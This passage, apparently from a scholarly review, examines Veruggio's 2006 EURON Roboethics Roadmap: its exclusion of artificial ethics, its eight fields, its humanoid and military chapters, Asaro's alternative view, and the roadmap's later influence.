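He also restricted the roadmap to the ethics of people and left out artificial ethics, for three reasons. He thought moral robots, like conscious ones, were too far off. He considered other problems more urgent, including terrorism, implants in the human body, and the use of military robots against populations without such technology. He also thought that roboethics had to become established in society before anyone could build ethics into a robot's control system.

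All three reasons concern timing, so a later release could have included artificial ethics. In an article for The Engineer, a British trade magazine, apparently from 2007, Veruggio gave a more fundamental reason, that ethics requires a person with free will and robots have none. If he is right, artificial ethics is a mistake at any time. With this argument, Veruggio also takes a position on the four views of robots that the roadmap only describes, since Floridi's moral agents do not need free will.

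The roadmap is an open list of issues because Veruggio thought the questions had no easy answers and his group had no mandate to declare principles. He wanted parliaments, laboratories, professional bodies, companies, schools and the media to help develop it. He made a similar point in The Engineer about South Korea's plan for a robot charter. A charter should contain answers, he wrote, but roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

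An open list is easier to correct than a code, but an engineer who ignores an item on it has not broken a rule. The roadmap also lists thirteen principles "to be followed in Roboethics", including human dignity, informed consent, privacy and responsibility towards the biosphere. Veruggio does not rank them or explain what to do when they conflict.

### The eight fields

Each field has its own chapter, with short lists of benefits, problems and recommendations.

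| Field | What it includes | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Robots with human-like bodies | Technical and legal standards for commercial robots |
| Advanced production systems | Industrial arms and assembly lines | Welfare policies and education to help workers change jobs |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Cleaners, babysitters, helpers for the elderly, networked houses | Updated safety standards, privacy laws, monitoring of lonely people's mental health |
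| Network robotics | Robots connected to the internet, robot teams | Updated international standards for fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robotics | Machines on land, at sea, in the air and in space | Research on the environmental effects |
| Health care and life quality | Surgical robots, artificial limbs and organs, care robots | A joint committee with bioethics experts, high security and reliability |
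| Military robotics | Weapons, robot soldiers, equipment that enhances soldiers | Public debate, critical thinking among researchers, working groups on international rules |
| Edutainment | Educational kits, toys, entertainment, art | Robotics in schools, monitoring of children and of product safety |

The chapters vary greatly in depth. Veruggio gives humanoids about three pages and industrial robots less than one, although he calls industrial robotics the main field of research, application and manufacturing. He lists only two problems for industrial robots, lost jobs and technical dependability. For network robotics he lists five problems, including hacking and privacy, but makes just one recommendation, on fault tolerance.

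The health chapter is the most disappointing. It covers artificial organs and devices that connect to the brain, but the problems it lists are cost, size, functionality, reliability and the surgeon's working conditions. It leaves out consent and the enhancement of healthy people, although Veruggio had named implants and augmentation among the urgent issues and raised questions about enhancement in an earlier chapter. He also lists better dexterity for the surgeon as a benefit and reduced dexterity as a problem. Both may be true, since a robot can improve on hand-held keyhole instruments and still give the surgeon less freedom than open surgery, but the chapter does not make that comparison.

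The edutainment chapter is long, but much of it promotes robotics as a school subject. It also suggests that sex robots could reduce the sexual exploitation of women and children. It offers no evidence for this and makes no recommendation about such robots.

### Humanoids

Veruggio traces the wish to build humanoids to an old human dream and to practical needs. Europeans, he writes, want to be the creators of a mechanical being in human form, while the Japanese want to replicate nature carefully. Because humanoids are expensive and delicate, he expects people to use them mainly where a human shape matters. His examples include caring for children and the elderly, guiding museum visitors, office work, entertainment, advertising and sex.

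He lists five benefits of humanoids. They could help with very difficult tasks and be reliable companions, adapt to many situations, and do work that needs a human shape. In Japan, they could help old people stay active without becoming a burden to others. Research on them could also produce models for studying the human body and for training, which could benefit health care and education.

Six of the problems are about the machine and its control:

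- the robot may judge its own actions unreliably
- its designers may be unable to predict its behaviour
- investigators may be unable to trace how it reached a decision
- people may be unable to identify an individual robot
- a wrong action may endanger living beings or the environment
- someone with bad intentions may take control of it

Some of the risks of humanoids are social. They may replace workers and cause psychological harm, such as unhealthy attachment, panic, confusion between the real and the artificial, or a feeling of being subordinate to robots. Veruggio also warns that people could use humanoids to control other people long before the machines become conscious.

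His main recommendation is for working groups inside standards committees to study international rules for commercial robots. He suggests five subjects for these rules:

- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour "is not guaranteed".
- **Security:** hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
- **Traceability:** a recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does.
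- **Identification:** robots should have serial and identification numbers, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords should protect the sensitive data a robot needs or collects.

These are among the most practical proposals in the roadmap, because a standards committee could turn each into a requirement and test whether a robot meets it. The limit on autonomy is the hardest to apply. Nobody can fully guarantee the behaviour of a robot that learns, so the condition for limiting its autonomy would nearly always be met. A useful standard would have to specify how much uncertainty is acceptable and what the robot does when an operator intervenes. If the robot stops while lifting a patient out of bed, for example, it could injure the patient.

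The recorder conflicts with privacy because documenting everything a household robot does also documents much of what the family does. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the recording, but it does not settle whether the manufacturer, an insurer or the police may read it. Veruggio lists the conflict between privacy and traceability among the general ethical issues but does not return to it here.

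The recommendations are much weaker on social problems. The industrial chapter includes some advice on unemployment, and the chapters on homes and toys recommend psychological monitoring, but Veruggio recommends nothing specific against using robots to control people. His two remaining recommendations for humanoids are to train engineers to monitor the longer-term effects of robotics and to promote the "spirit" of the Fukuoka declaration, whose optimistic predictions give engineers little guidance.

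Veruggio gave humanoids so much space because they combine almost all the characteristics of other robots, and he expected them to raise nearly all the same problems. By that reasoning, many of the recommendations for humanoids should also apply to other robots, but most of the later chapters do not take them up.

### Military robots

The military chapter covers intelligent weapons, humanoid robot soldiers, and human soldiers with artificial sensors or exoskeletons. It lists four benefits: greater strength in battle, fewer deaths in the army that has the robots, better performance by enhanced soldiers, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans".

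Veruggio gives no argument for that last claim, and it needs one. A robot cannot kill out of anger or fear, which may prevent some crimes, but it also cannot feel pity, and it will carry out an illegal order if nothing in its program stops it. Arkin's case for ethical military robots depended on artificial ethics, which Veruggio had excluded from the roadmap. The chapter therefore lists a possible benefit without examining how anyone would achieve it.

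Veruggio's list of problems also weakens the claim. He says military robots may be unable to cope with a complex hostile environment, may behave unpredictably after learning, and may make it hard to tell humans from robots, though it is unclear whether the robots or the soldiers would have this trouble. A machine with these faults could easily kill the wrong person, even if it was calm. The list also omits the use of robots against populations without comparable technology, which he had given as a reason for concentrating on human ethics.

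The military chapter's recommendations are more general than those for humanoids. They call for public debate about the problems facing democracies, critical thinking among scientists in military research, and working groups on compliance with international regulations. The roadmap recommends the recorder and the operator's power to limit autonomy for commercial robots, but the military chapter does not extend them to weapons, where they would matter most.

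### Asaro's case against separating the questions

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, also published in December, Asaro (2006) argued that robot ethics should cover three subjects together: the ethics of people who design and use robots, the ethical systems built into robots, and how people treat robots. The article directly follows Veruggio and Operto's in *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), an issue of the International Review of Information Ethics. Asaro does not cite the roadmap, so the article is an alternative to it rather than a reply.

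Asaro argues that the three subjects belong together because people and robots act as parts of one system, and the underlying question is how to distribute responsibility within it. A robot that dispenses medicine in a hospital, for example, can serve patients in order of arrival until a drug runs short in an epidemic, when it may have to compare their needs. If the designers build in the hospital's existing policy, the robot enforces that policy's moral judgements.

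Veruggio could reply that human ethics already covers this case, since the designers chose the policy and remain responsible for it. But judging their choice requires examining the rule the robot follows, so for such a robot the designer's ethics and the ethics in the machine cannot be studied separately. They are easier to separate for a welding robot, which does not have to choose between people.

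Asaro also distinguished several degrees of moral ability. A robot has moral significance if its decisions have serious consequences, even if it decides by rolling dice. It has moral intelligence if its designers give it values or principles for making those decisions, and dynamic moral intelligence if it can learn new ones. Full moral agency might also require consciousness or the ability to feel pain, for example. Veruggio's argument about free will rules out only full agency. Engineers could build the simpler kinds of ethical reasoning into a robot without giving it free will, and Asaro thought a rudimentary form of moral learning was already possible with the technology of 2006.

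The two men agree more than this suggests. Asaro warned that people might call robots moral agents too early and so escape responsibility for what they do through robots. He wanted robot ethics to prevent harm first and settle the moral status of robots later. He also thought legal liability was a better starting point than moral theory, because courts already assign responsibility in complicated cases.

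Robot soldiers were Asaro's most demanding case. Human soldiers follow rules about when they may use force, but they also rely on background knowledge and a moral sense to tell civilians from enemies. Asaro thought engineers would find it difficult to build these into a robot and were unlikely to do so. This is a direct reason to doubt that military robots would be more ethical, and the roadmap needed to address an objection like this.

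Veruggio's separation still has a practical advantage. Capurro observes that discussions of "moral machines" sometimes blur the difference between thinking ethically about robots and making robots think ethically. The roadmap keeps the two apart, which helped Veruggio make concrete proposals, while Asaro said his article had no room for substantial solutions. The separation is a reasonable way to order the work, but it no longer holds when a robot has to make decisions that people would regard as moral.

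Leaving out robots' rights was less unusual. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists the roadmap among several works that excluded the moral consideration of robots. *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*, a survey of robot ethics by Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011), also set the question aside. The roadmap considers some effects of people's relationships with robots, such as a child's attachment to a toy, but only as risks to the person.

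### What became of the final recommendations

The roadmap ends with four recommendations for further work:

- bring roboethics to the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission
- create a roboethics community across disciplines and cultures, along the lines of bioethics committees
- open a special interest group on roboethics inside EURON
- promote public discussion of the subject

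Veruggio's December conference paper lists different next steps: internet discussion of the roadmap, training for engineers and promotion of the Fukuoka declaration. It does not mention the European Group on Ethics or the proposed group in EURON.

There is no evidence that the roadmap led anyone to take the subject to the European Group on Ethics. In The Engineer, Veruggio said he still hoped for international forums supported by UNESCO and the EU, but he did not mention the group.

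A community did develop, but it looked more like a series of conferences than a bioethics committee, which can review and object to a particular proposal. The Rome workshop included Asaro as well as Veruggio and Operto. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports that ethics later became a regular topic at leading robotics conferences. The Technical Committee on Roboethics was older than the EURON roadmap, so the roadmap's recommendation cannot explain all of this activity.

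It is unclear whether EURON ever opened the special interest group. In June 2006, a month before the roadmap recommended creating one, *The Sunday Times* quoted Henrik Christensen as a member of EURON's "ethics group". Perhaps an informal group existed, or the reporters meant the people working on the Atelier. EURON's contract ended in April 2008, which left little time for a new group. Capurro lists three workshops on ethical, legal and economic issues that euRobotics, a later European robotics organisation, held in Edinburgh in March 2017. They resemble what Veruggio wanted, but nothing connects them to his recommendation.

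Veruggio promoted discussion himself, for example in an article in The Engineer, although its readers were mostly engineers. He wrote there that the South Korean charter and similar work by the Japanese government "follow" the European project. Both came later, but he did not show that either government used the roadmap.

### Later use of the roadmap

Pagallo drew heavily on the roadmap, taking its fields and its list of humanoid problems as a starting point for questions of legal responsibility. The roadmap had identified the problem of liability, but he had to look for solutions in other material, including Asaro's work on liability and a comparison between robots and slaves in Roman law. The comparison interested him because someone else had to answer for harm that a slave caused.

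*The History of AI Rights Research* provides a rough measure of Veruggio's wider influence. In a keyword search of about 270 works, 34% contained "robot ethics", 14% contained "roboethics" and 8% contained "Veruggio". The roadmap deliberately left out AI rights, so these figures may understate his influence on roboticists.

Recent work still refers to the roadmap. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a paper on social robots, cites Veruggio's conference paper. Araiza-Illan and colleagues mention the roadmap, which they date to 2007, as an early example of the robotics community's interest in ethics. Their own roadmap came from a seminar in Germany in September 2023. One of its 31 authors is Raja Chatila, whose laboratory had been a partner in the proposal for the Atelier.

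Like Veruggio, Araiza-Illan and colleagues place responsibility on people and leave their list of issues open. They go further by identifying research gaps, suggesting who might fill them, and including animals among those whose interests matter. They acknowledge that their group did not cover the law and mostly represented wealthy Western countries. They do not assess how well the 2006 roadmap worked, and no history of robot ethics from 2025 or 2026 appears to either.
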